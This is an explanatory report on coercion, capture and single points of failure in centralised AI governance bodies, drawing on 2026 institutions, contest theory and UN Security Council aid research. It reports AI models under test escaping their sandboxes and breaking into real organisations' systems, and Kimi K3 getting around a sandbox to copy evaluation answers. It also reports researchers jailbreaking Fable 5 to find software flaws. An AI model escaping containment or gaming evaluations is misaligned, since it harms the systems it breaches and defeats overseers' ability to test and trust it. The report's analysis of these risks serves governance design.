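# Single points of failure and coercion risk in centralised AI governance bodies

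## What central AI governance bodies are and how one can fail

A central AI governance body is an institution that alone holds some authority over artificial intelligence, such as the power to inspect, license, switch off or develop frontier systems (the most advanced of their day). Governments have so far founded only weak bodies of this kind. Stronger ones have been proposed, many modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. Such a body concentrates authority that others would like to control. States, companies, criminals or AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) could attack it to change its decisions or to prevent it from making any.

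Most of these bodies are still proposals, so there is little record of how they perform under pressure. The account of present powers below is based on existing institutes, laws and a UN panel, while the account of failure uses an invented licensing office and is reasoning rather than evidence.

### What the bodies can do at the end of 2026

The simplest authority a governance body can have is the authority to examine AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reported that President Trump created it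 in 2025 from the former AI Safety Institute to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that may endanger national security. The British institute also works by voluntary agreement, so developers can decline. Until October 2026, the White House kept new American models from the British testers by asking developers not to share them.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has even less power. It sets no rules and enforces no standards (Lennon and Mohamed, *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*). The General Assembly established the panel of 40 experts by resolution in August 2025 (OECD, *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, 2026). The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive one in 2027. An attacker who gained influence over the panel could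 distort what governments believe about AI, but could not use it to give companies orders.

An inspector with a right of entry would be a much stronger institution, and this is what people usually mean by an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA was founded in 1957 and has a permanent technical presence in countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nothing comparable exists for AI laboratories, as Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, pointed out in July 2026. His own proposal is modest. The UN would assemble a small evaluation unit from assets it already owns, and the laboratories would extend to it the voluntary agreements they honour in London and Washington. Others want more. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports one such call.

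The main obstacle is that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and neither shows much willingness to admit inspectors. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank. Accascina answers that Washington and Moscow looked just as unwilling in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. That comparison leaves out the crisis that preceded the IAEA. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When states discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, he found neither appetite nor money for an ambitious new institution.

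Regulators can compel AI developers to act. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from these developers, evaluate their models, order models withdrawn from the European market and impose fines. But it does not issue licences, so developers do not need its permission to train a model. Aguirre wants every country to require licences before both development and release.

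The United States has no federal law specifically governing these models, as NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* noted, yet its government has acted much like a licensor. In June 2026 a directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the company could not check nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The Commerce Department then authorised the release of Anthropic's most capable model to roughly a hundred American institutions. Accascina attributes both the suspension and the selective release to the White House. Export control can evidently become a permission system without anyone designing it as one or deciding who may review its orders.

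Existing authority over AI chips is coarse. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence to export advanced chips, which affects where they end up, but this power doesn't let it control chips already running in a data centre. An off switch would let authorised parties disable AI chips or data centres, on site or remotely. A central body with sole control of such a switch is still only a proposal.

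A central body can also be a single project that builds the most advanced AI. The best-known design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. It would concentrate more power than any other body described here, because it would hold both the exclusive authority to build advanced AI and the AI itself. Others have sketched a looser joint project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that many states once owned together.

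There are still good reasons to want central bodies. Chesterman notes that when rules differ between countries, companies can move to the more permissive ones. Most states cannot test a frontier model themselves, and a shared inspector would give them an assurance that Accascina thinks only two countries now have. Developers might prefer one credible examiner to many separate national deals. When companies police access to dangerous capabilities themselves, each sets its own criteria for whom to trust and when to cut someone off. Scholars who favour several overlapping bodies can accept these reasons and still object to putting the authority in one place.

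### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, according to the Reuters report *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, carried by CNA. By 19 October, the Greek outlet InfoCom counted 499 names in *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). In an earlier appeal in September 2024, three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other leading scientists asked for better safeguards, as Fortune (2024) reported.

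A series of incidents prompted the new letter. Models under test escaped their sandboxes (closed computing environments) and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet.

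The scientists recommend that organisations start by keeping models with hacking skills off the internet altogether. They also call for an international body, established in consultation with governments and experts, to standardise good practice for looser containment, in which a model has controlled internet access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would record and track them, and the reports would eventually become public.

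The signatories are asking for much less than the body to "oversee" advanced AI that headlines described. They do not ask that the body inspect laboratories, license models or switch anything off. It would have less authority than the EU AI Office but more than the UN panel, since developers would have to report to it. Even so, its register would be worth stealing until the reports were published, because it would contain worked examples of how AI systems had escaped and whose defences had failed.

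Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories are closer to this view than it seems, because they accept that the incidents can be seen as lapses in standard cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act is sufficient for the risks from rogue AI. Her claim is harder to reconcile with the incidents, which arose during testing, before the systems reached customers, and mostly at American companies. A law that works largely through the European market has less effect there.

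By late November no government had founded the body. Four days before the letter, a new US task force had said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. That requirement overlaps with part of the body's proposed role, at national level. On 9 November the Élysée, President Macron's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the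 French group CeSIA that the call lacked enforcement power.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also wanted greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). This is similar to the scientists' request that organisations report containment failures and that the reports eventually become public. The General Assembly set an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, to build support ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

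### How a licensing office fails

Suppose a treaty creates a Licensing Office. Nobody in its member states may train an AI model above a certain size without a licence, and a licence is valid only if the board approves it and the office's computer signs it with a secret digital key. The office's premises and only data centre are in one country, its host state. Three governments pay most of the budget. One cloud company supplies the machines on which the staff test models. The office also keeps copies of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

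A *single point of failure* is a part whose loss or compromise makes the whole system fail, because nothing else can do its work. The signing key is one, because no developer can get a licence if the office loses it, and a thief who copies it can forge licences at will. The test machines are also one if no other supplier could replace them soon enough. For the treaty as a whole, the office itself is a single point of failure, since no other institution may issue licences. The British and American institutes are less exposed to this risk, because they do similar work and neither has the sole right to do it.

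*Coercion* means getting someone to act or refrain from acting by threatening harm or the loss of something they need. A gang that threatens the director's children is coercing her, and so is a host state whose foreign ministry hints that staff visas will lapse unless a certain licence is approved. Offering a bribe is not itself coercion, because a director who refuses it is no worse off than before, but if she accepts, the briber can then threaten to expose her.

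*Capture* is a slower failure, in which lasting influence leads a body to serve an outside interest, with or without threats. If half of the examiners come from one developer and hope to go back there, their idea of an acceptable model may drift towards that developer's over the years, even if nobody threatens them. Critics of the UN panel raised a related worry in Tech Policy Press. They pointed to a private fund rooted in technology-sector wealth and asked for itemised disclosure of each member's interests. Their complaint is about missing safeguards and does not establish that anyone has captured the panel.

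An outsider who gains influence through coercion or capture may use it for a takeover or a blockade. In a *takeover*, the outsider can make the body act as they wish, for example by having the office license a dangerous model or revoke a competitor's licence. In a *blockade*, the outsider can stop the body from acting but cannot direct it, as when the cloud company turns off the test machines and applications pile up. A blockade can be easier. If four of five board members must approve each licence, an outsider has to control four of them to get a false licence approved, but only two to block all licences.

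How much harm a blockade does depends on what happens when the governance body doesn't respond. If, for example, developers may go ahead after hearing nothing for 90 days, the scheme is fail-open, meaning that activity continues without a response from the body. A developer with an unsafe model then has a reason to stop the body from answering. Under a fail-closed rule, nobody may proceed without an answer. This keeps unsafe models out, but it lets a blockader halt every developer in the member states, or demand something in return for not doing so.

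All of this can happen with an honest director in charge. Abuse of power by the office's own leaders is a different risk. Without any outside pressure, a director might refuse licences to companies that criticised her, or use the office to hand one government a monopoly. Courts, audits and votes of dismissal guard against such abuse. Protecting an honest director from outside pressure takes other measures, such as bodyguards, spare suppliers and secret ballots. The two kinds of remedy sometimes conflict. If the three funding governments can dismiss the director overnight, they can remove one who abuses her power, but they can also threaten an honest one with dismissal.

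A takeover combines the two risks. An outsider who controls the director and enough of the board has every power that those leaders could have abused. The licences still carry a valid signature, so developers and member states may see nothing unusual. The powers that the treaty grants set the maximum damage in both cases. A limit aimed at bad leaders, such as a duty to publish the reasons for every licence, can therefore also hamper an outsider who controls good ones.

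### Where an outsider can press

A governance body can fail when it loses something it depends on, such as money, premises, visas, electricity, computers or access to the models it is supposed to judge. A chokepoint is a supply, service or permission that the body cannot do without and that a single outsider can cut off. The British institute's reliance on American models is a current example, and its staff did nothing wrong to cause it.

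A governance body can also fail through the people who make its decisions. In the hypothetical office, these are the director, the five board members and the few engineers who can operate the signing key. An outsider may threaten or blackmail them, offer them jobs, or have them dismissed. Junior staff may also be targets if the board relies on their test results and never sees the model itself.

The remaining route is the physical and digital infrastructure: the building, the data centre, the key and the stored weights, which an attacker can steal, sabotage or bomb. Incidents in 2026 suggest that AI agents are a plausible threat here. InfoCom reported that Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, got around a sandbox based on the British institute's testing framework and copied evaluation answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The institute itself was not attacked, but a body that tests dangerous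 models relies on such sandboxes, and a model being tested may find a flaw in one before any other outsider does.

Several routes to failure can also open at once through what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event compromises several supposedly independent safeguards. If the host state turns hostile, it can cut the electricity, arrest the director and send police into the server room on the same morning. A backup generator, an incorruptible director and a locked vault are not independent safeguards against that state, because all three are on its territory.

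## Why concentrated authority attracts attackers

An outsider will usually pressure a governance body only if the likely gain justifies the effort and risk. Concentrating authority makes the body a more valuable target, but it also lets defenders put all their guards, engineers and money in one place. The evidence on which effect is larger is indirect. It consists of contest theory with invented numbers, a laboratory game, one think-piece about AI, and decades of aid data from the UN Security Council.

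### The attacker's calculation

Economists often model a struggle between an attacker and a defender as a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the attacker's effort is *a* and the defender's is *d*, both measured as a cost, the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). An attacker who matches the defender's effort has a 50% chance of success, and one who makes three times the defender's effort has a 75% chance. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, call this the lottery version of the contest, because luck plays a large part and the side that spends less can still win.

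If the prize is worth V to the attacker, the expected profit from effort a against defence d is V × a/(a + d) − a. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by less than the one before, so the attacker should stop when one more unit adds one unit of expected prize. This occurs when Vd/(a + d)² = 1, which gives a best effort of √(Vd) − d if V exceeds d. If V is no greater than d, the attacker does best not to attack.

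An attacker who chooses the optimal level of effort succeeds with probability 1 − √(d/V), where d is the strength of the defence and V is the value of the prize. The risk therefore depends only on the ratio of defence to prize, so doubling the prize raises the risk unless the defence at least doubles too.

Suppose, for illustration, that control of a regulator is worth 100 to an attacker, the regulator spends 25 on defence, and the attacker's chance of success equals its share of their combined spending. The attacker maximises its expected profit by spending 25, which gives it a 50% chance of taking control. Now suppose the regulator gains a monopoly, so that no other institution can contradict its decisions, and the value of control rises to 225. If the regulator still spends 25 on defence, the attacker spends 50 and its chance of success rises to 67%. Its expected profit quadruples, from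 25 to 100. The regulator would have to spend about 56 on defence to bring the risk back to 50%.

People attack harder for a larger prize, at least in the laboratory. Kovenock and his co-authors had 96 Purdue University students play a game with four targets, in which the attacker needed to win only one and the defender had to hold them all. When the experimenters doubled the attacker's prize from 40 to 80 tokens, average spending on attack under the lottery rule rose from 4.4 to 7.8 tokens per target, and attackers won 68% of the time instead of 51%. The defenders, whose prize had not changed, spent almost the same amount as before. The students earned about $25 each and risked no punishment, so the experiment supports the claim that larger prizes draw stronger attacks but provides little evidence of how large the effect is in the real world.

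### When splitting authority helps and when it hurts

Now suppose that four regulators share the authority, each with a quarter of the prize and a quarter of the defence. The ratio of defence to prize is unchanged, so each attack still has a 50% chance of success. If the four attacks are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 6%, but the chance that at least one does is 94%.

Splitting authority among several institutions makes it much harder to seize control of the whole system, because an attacker must compromise every one of them. But if each institution stores a copy of the model weights, a thief needs to breach only one, so each extra copy makes theft easier.

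The contrast becomes sharper when the attacker plans around it. The 6% and 94% figures assume that each regulator is worth 25 to the attacker, regardless of what happens to the others. If the attacker instead gains 100 when all four fall and nothing otherwise, no level of effort is worthwhile, because the attacker has to put effort into four contests and losing any one of them ruins the plan. But if one breach yields the full 100, the best plan is to put an effort of about 4.6 into attacking each regulator. This takes less total effort than attacking the single regulator did, and it succeeds 89% of the time.

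| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Total defence | Attacker's best total effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body, prize 100 | 25 | 25 | Falls 50% of the time |
| One body with a monopoly, prize 225 | 25 | 50 | Falls 67% of the time |
| Four bodies, prize 25 at each | 25 | 25 | At least one falls 94% of the time, all four 6% |
| Four bodies, prize 100 only if all fall | 25 | 0 | The attacker stays away |
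| Four bodies, prize 100 if any one falls | 25 | 18.5 | The attacker wins 89% of the time |

Another kind of model, the Colonel Blotto game, leads to the same conclusion. In this game, two sides with limited budgets divide their resources among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of research on these games, presents a theorem about a defender who must hold all *n* points against an attacker who needs only one. The defender does exactly as well as if it were guarding a single prize against an opponent with *n* times the budget.

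With equal budgets and one point to guard, the defender holds out half the time. If the defender must hold four points, this falls to one time in eight, and the defender needs four times the attacker's budget to restore even odds. The defender's best strategy is to pick an amount at random and commit that same amount to each point, while the attacker's is to put everything into one point chosen at random. The same odds favour a divided system when the attacker must win at every point.

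So the number of institutions matters less than the rule that combines their decisions. As with the licensing office's board, requiring every regulator's approval makes a takeover harder and a blockade easier. If a licence from any one regulator is enough, an outsider can get a dangerous model approved through the weakest regulator but must stop all four to block a licence. Rules that require some but not all regulators to agree fall in between, and theory is less useful for analysing them. According to Paarporn and Marden, researchers have found exact solutions for majority contests only when there are three points to fight over.

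### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation above has one main omission, which is that defenders can respond. It fixes the defence at 25, but a body whose authority has grown should be worth more to its members as well as to its enemies. Kovenock et al. also solve the contest in which both sides choose their effort. With a single target, the attacker's chance of success is the attacker's valuation divided by the sum of both sides' valuations. If a monopoly is worth 225 to each side, each spends about 56 and the risk stays at one half. The risk therefore rises to 0.67 only if the defence grows more slowly than the prize.

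One reason to expect such a lag is that member states would have to pay for protection every year against an attack that may never come, and each would like the others to pay. Another is that a rival state might value control of the body more than any member values its independence. When one breach is enough for the attacker to win and the attacker values the prize highly enough, the theory predicts that the defender will sometimes protect nothing. In the laboratory game with the larger prize, defenders left all four targets unprotected 12% of the time, fairly close to the predicted 17%.

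The 6% figure also depends on the four attacks being independent. They would not be independent if there were a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in security software that all four regulators use. In the extreme case, where a single event determines whether all four attacks succeed or fail, the chance that all four succeed is 50%.

The model also assumes a single attacker who knows how strong the defence is, can afford any profitable attack and fears no punishment. In practice, a criminal gang may be unable to pay for an attack that would be worth its cost, and a state may hold back because it fears retaliation. These constraints make attacks less likely, but a larger prize may also attract attackers who had previously ignored the body. The model also treats defensive effort as a single quantity, although money spent on firewalls does not protect a director from blackmail.

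Attackers also make mistakes. Under the lottery rule, the students playing attackers should have spread their tokens over all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked one target or none. Excluding players who spent wildly, those who concentrated on one target earned less than those who attacked all four.

The value of the prize is fixed in the model, but the people who design an institution can reduce it. If control is worth 25 to an attacker and the defence is also 25, the attacker has nothing to gain. This is a reason to have inspectors examine model weights at the developer's site rather than keep copies. Giving a body less to steal can protect it as well as a larger security budget, but a body with fewer powers may also be less useful.

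### One Western AGI project or several

The same trade-off arises for a body that builds advanced AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) addresses this most directly, considering what would happen if Western efforts to build AGI merged into a single project. Forethought calls the paper a rough note, and it contains reasoning rather than measurements. The project it considers is also narrower than the global consortium described earlier, since China would still have its own projects.

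Forethought first gives two reasons to expect a merged project to be more secure. It would have a smaller attack surface, with fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more resources for defence, because it would be larger than any of the projects it replaced and its close ties to the US government would probably give it access to the best protection the state can provide.

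A single AI project might provoke more serious attacks than separate projects would, and sooner, before its defences were ready. Some of the attack surface grows with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could have more weak points than several smaller ones together. Forethought also questions whether separate projects would have to be much less secure. The government could protect several companies or require them to meet high standards, and research could make strong security cheaper for everyone.

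Forethought thinks a merger would make the weights harder to steal but also strengthen the motive to steal them, so it is unclear whether theft would become more or less likely. In the contest model, the added difficulty raises *d* and the stronger motive raises *V*, so the answer depends on which grows by the larger proportion.

The balance may differ between attackers. Forethought expects a merger to be more likely to reduce the spread of dangerous models in general than to prevent theft by China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive than before. An example with invented numbers shows how a merger could do the first but not the second. Suppose that it doubles the defence from 25 to 50. A criminal gang that values the weights at 49 had a 29% chance of stealing them before the merger and now has no reason to try. A rival state's valuation rises from 100 to 225, and its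 chance of stealing them rises slightly, from 50% to 53%.

The contest model also suggests a stronger case for merging than the point about resources alone. If several companies hold models of similar ability, a thief needs to break into only one of them, however secure the others are. Merging helps less if the leading model is far ahead of the rest, because the thief will then want that one in particular. Merging also doesn't protect against sabotage, which can halt a single project more completely than several. Forethought mentions that China might try to slow a merged American effort, for example by blockading Taiwan.

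Forethought judges that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power in so few hands. It acknowledges that this judgement could be wrong if one project can be made secure enough but several cannot. It sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, but says it has no special expertise on the question.

### Aid to temporary members of the Security Council

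The best place to look for measured evidence that authority attracts pressure is an older institution, the UN Security Council. It is the only UN organ whose decisions bind every member state. Its five permanent members each have a veto, and its ten temporary members serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again. A resolution needs nine votes, so the permanent members cannot pass one alone, which makes the temporary members' votes valuable. Most of the world's countries gain such a vote from time to time and lose it on a fixed date, so researchers can compare how others treat them with and without it.

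Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, made this comparison for developing countries, using records of American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 to 2001. They compared each country with itself in other years and accounted for worldwide changes in aid and for regional trends. This removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as the tendency of large regional powers to win seats more often.

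American aid to a country rose by 59% on average while it held a seat on the UN Security Council. This estimate is imprecise and passes only the weakest of the usual tests of statistical significance. The pattern across years is more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council, as a measure of how much its votes mattered. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the third of years with the least coverage, but their aid rose by nearly 170% in the third with the most, or about $45 million a year for a typical developing country.

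| Increase in aid while on the Council | All years | Most newsworthy years |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 59% | Nearly 170% |
| From the United Nations | 8% (not statistically significant) | 53% |

Aid had not yet risen in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed higher during the two-year term and then fell back almost to its old level. This timing does not fit well with two other explanations, that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs or that more skilful diplomats won the country both the seat and the aid. Greater awareness or better diplomacy should not disappear when the term ends. Governments also campaign for seats years ahead, when they can hardly foresee which years will bring a war or a crisis.

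Some of the money came through the UN. Among its five largest aid agencies, UNICEF showed the clearest increase, with its aid to Council members rising by 63% in important years. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Kuziemko and Werker point out that donors earmark some of UNICEF's money for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing its own contributions rather than those of other countries.

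The extra aid is surprising because the temporary members have so little formal power. By one standard index of voting power, each permanent member holds 19.6% of the power in the Council and each temporary member less than 0.2%. The aid may be partly because governments want more than the nine votes they need. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, cite research in which unanimous resolutions raised American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. Members of an AI licensing board could likewise face pressure even when no single vote decides the outcome, if unanimous decisions carry more weight with companies and courts.

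Kuziemko and Werker did not test whether aid changed anyone's vote. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and sponsors usually know the result before they call a vote. Dreher and his co-authors came closer to such a test by collecting 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members received more American aid and larger loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) only when they voted with the United States. Even this does not prove that money bought the votes, because a government moving closer to Washington may both vote with it and receive more aid.

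The United States paid friendly members of the UN Security Council openly, and used the international lenders, over which it has great influence, for countries whose support would have been awkward to buy in public. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in the 1970s. American aid to Bangladesh, a less friendly country, fell in 1979, while IMF loan commitments to it rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year. Someone watching only for direct payments would have missed the second case. An AI body that asked its board members to declare gifts from governments could miss similar favours from a development bank or a cloud company.

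Earlier work on the World Bank and the IMF found a weaker effect. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council received more World Bank projects but not larger loans. Their companion study of the IMF found that members were more likely to be in a lending programme and had fewer conditions to meet, but did not receive larger loans. Both studies measured membership rather than votes, so they averaged countries that had supported the United States with countries that had opposed it, which may be why they found no effect on loan size.

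The United States has used coercion as well as rewards to influence votes. It cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq. In 2017, President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that voted against the United States, after Security Council members backed a resolution criticising his recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. However, the statistics mostly measure rewards. They also cover only one powerful state and votes cast by governments, so they cannot show how often an outsider would try to pressure an individual official, or how often it would work.

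Selling a vote may also harm the country that holds the seat. In *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009) found that members' economies shrank by 3.5% relative to comparable countries over a two-year term and the two years after it. The political-science site Good Authority reported that they also found members became less democratic during their terms. These results are easier to explain if much of the benefit goes to the leaders who decide how to vote. An outsider who wants a vote would then have to satisfy only those leaders, even if the deal leaves the rest of the country worse off.

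## Pressure from host states, suppliers and funders

An outsider can put pressure on a governance body without having votes on its board if it controls something the body cannot work without. The evidence comes from existing AI institutes and companies, mostly in 2026, and from older research on banking and the internet. The closest case is Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for the models it tests.

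### How a chokepoint works

If the hypothetical Licensing Office can replace its cloud company within days, losing it is only a nuisance. Otherwise, the company can demand something in return for continued service, such as approving a licence or delaying a report. The office then has to weigh the harm of giving in against what it might lose by refusing.

Suppose the office's board rates six months without test machines as a loss of 100 points, and sees a 20% chance that the cloud company will switch the machines off if the office publishes a damaging report. The expected loss from publishing is 0.2 × 100 = 20 points. A board that decides on this basis alone will withhold any report it values at less than 20 points. If a second company could take over within three weeks, the loss from a shutdown might fall to 12 points. With the same 20% chance of a shutdown, the board would then withhold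 only reports it values at less than 2.4 points.

In this example, the cloud company has not switched anything off. It may not even have said anything, because a board that has watched it cut off another customer can infer that the same could happen to them. This makes the historical record hard to interpret, because a threat that works perfectly causes no outage or public dispute, and its only effect is that a report is never published.

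Carrying out a threat also hurts the party that made it. A cloud company that cuts off the office loses a customer and alarms others, so the board may doubt that the company would do it. A government's threat to order its companies to stop supplying the office is more credible, because the companies would bear most of the losses.

### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out the best-known theory of chokepoints. It argues that businesses prefer to join the network that others already use, so traffic gathers in a few hubs, and no single user then gains much by leaving. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted cheaper and faster messages and did not intend to give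 governments a means of coercion.

A state can use a hub to read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to restrict and penalise others' use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies together met both conditions. On the internet, the United States could collect information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. If the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned have to agree before any of them can close the network.

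One of Farrell and Newman's examples is ICANN, a central technical body. In the 1990s Jon Postel, an early leader of the internet, planned a global institution to run it with help from a UN agency. The American government threatened him with criminal sanctions if he did not back down. It gave authority over domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation under Californian law, whose power ultimately came from a contract with the Commerce Department. Farrell and Newman describe the resulting American veto as a backstop, meant mainly to keep other states from taking ICANN over, but ICANN still depended on one government for its authority.

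Drezner (2020) gathers much of the criticism of the theory in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*. He complains that commentators now describe almost anything as "weaponised", including situations that have little to do with networks. He also argues that a state that controls a hub will try coercion more often, against allies as well as enemies, because it can act alone and with little effort, but that its targets will not necessarily give in. American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela by the time he wrote, although threats to punish European firms that dealt with such countries had worked.

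Drezner's other objection is that, in the long run, a state that exploits a hub teaches everyone else to avoid it. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan during a dispute in 2010 and appeared to succeed, but the episode weakened its ability to do so again. Many attempts fail because the targets saw them coming and prepared. These failures are as hard to count as silent successes, so nobody can say with confidence how often coercion through chokepoints works.

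The theory only partly fits AI. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and its export-control law lets officials give them orders, so it meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions. But the British institute needs particular models from particular companies, rather than access to a network. That is closer to the older idea of one country depending on another for a good with no substitute, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate source of power. This may be the worse problem for an inspector, since a bank shut out of one network can look for another way to send money.

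### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026 the American government showed how fast it could close such a chokepoint. Anthropic had two new versions of its most capable model: Mythos 5, for vetted organisations, with some cybersecurity safeguards removed, and Fable 5, for the public, with more safeguards. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company, ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A worldwide shutdown followed a day after the order.

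The government gave national security as its reason. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* traces the concern to a report from Amazon, whose researchers said they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic replied that the method did not give access to the more sensitive abilities reserved for Mythos.

Many security specialists also objected. A group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, argued in a letter that other leading models had the same weakness and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). The letter had 42 signatures (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). One signatory, Katie Moussouris, wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read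 the research paper behind the order. Anthropic had given it to her and asked for her assessment. Hardly anyone without a stake could therefore judge whether the danger justified the order.

The shutdown affected organisations that had no part in the dispute. The US National Security Agency was using Mythos and lost it too. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute said that the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked Washington to inform them earlier if it planned anything similar.

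The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed the release of Mythos 5 to about a hundred American institutions but kept Fable 5 blocked. In his letter, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks, Fortune (2026) reported. He removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Europe waited longer for Mythos, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

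In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company fell short or circumstances changed. The company also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. The order therefore improved safety, though the specialists who signed the letter would say that the harm it did far outweighed the improvement.

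One official's letter was enough to do all this. If the danger had been as serious as the government believed, acting this quickly would have been valuable, since a committee of states might have argued for weeks. But nobody outside the government could examine the evidence first, and a mistake would have affected every user in the world. A global testing body would have had no protection from the ban, which applied by nationality and so would have covered most of its staff even in a Washington office.

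The order also influenced OpenAI, although the government had issued no directive against the company. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after talks with officials, and said it did not want such government reviews to become the long-term default. Nextgov links OpenAI's caution to uncertainty about the order. This looks like a chokepoint creating pressure without a formal demand, although OpenAI may also have shared some of the officials' security concerns.

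### The designation of Anthropic

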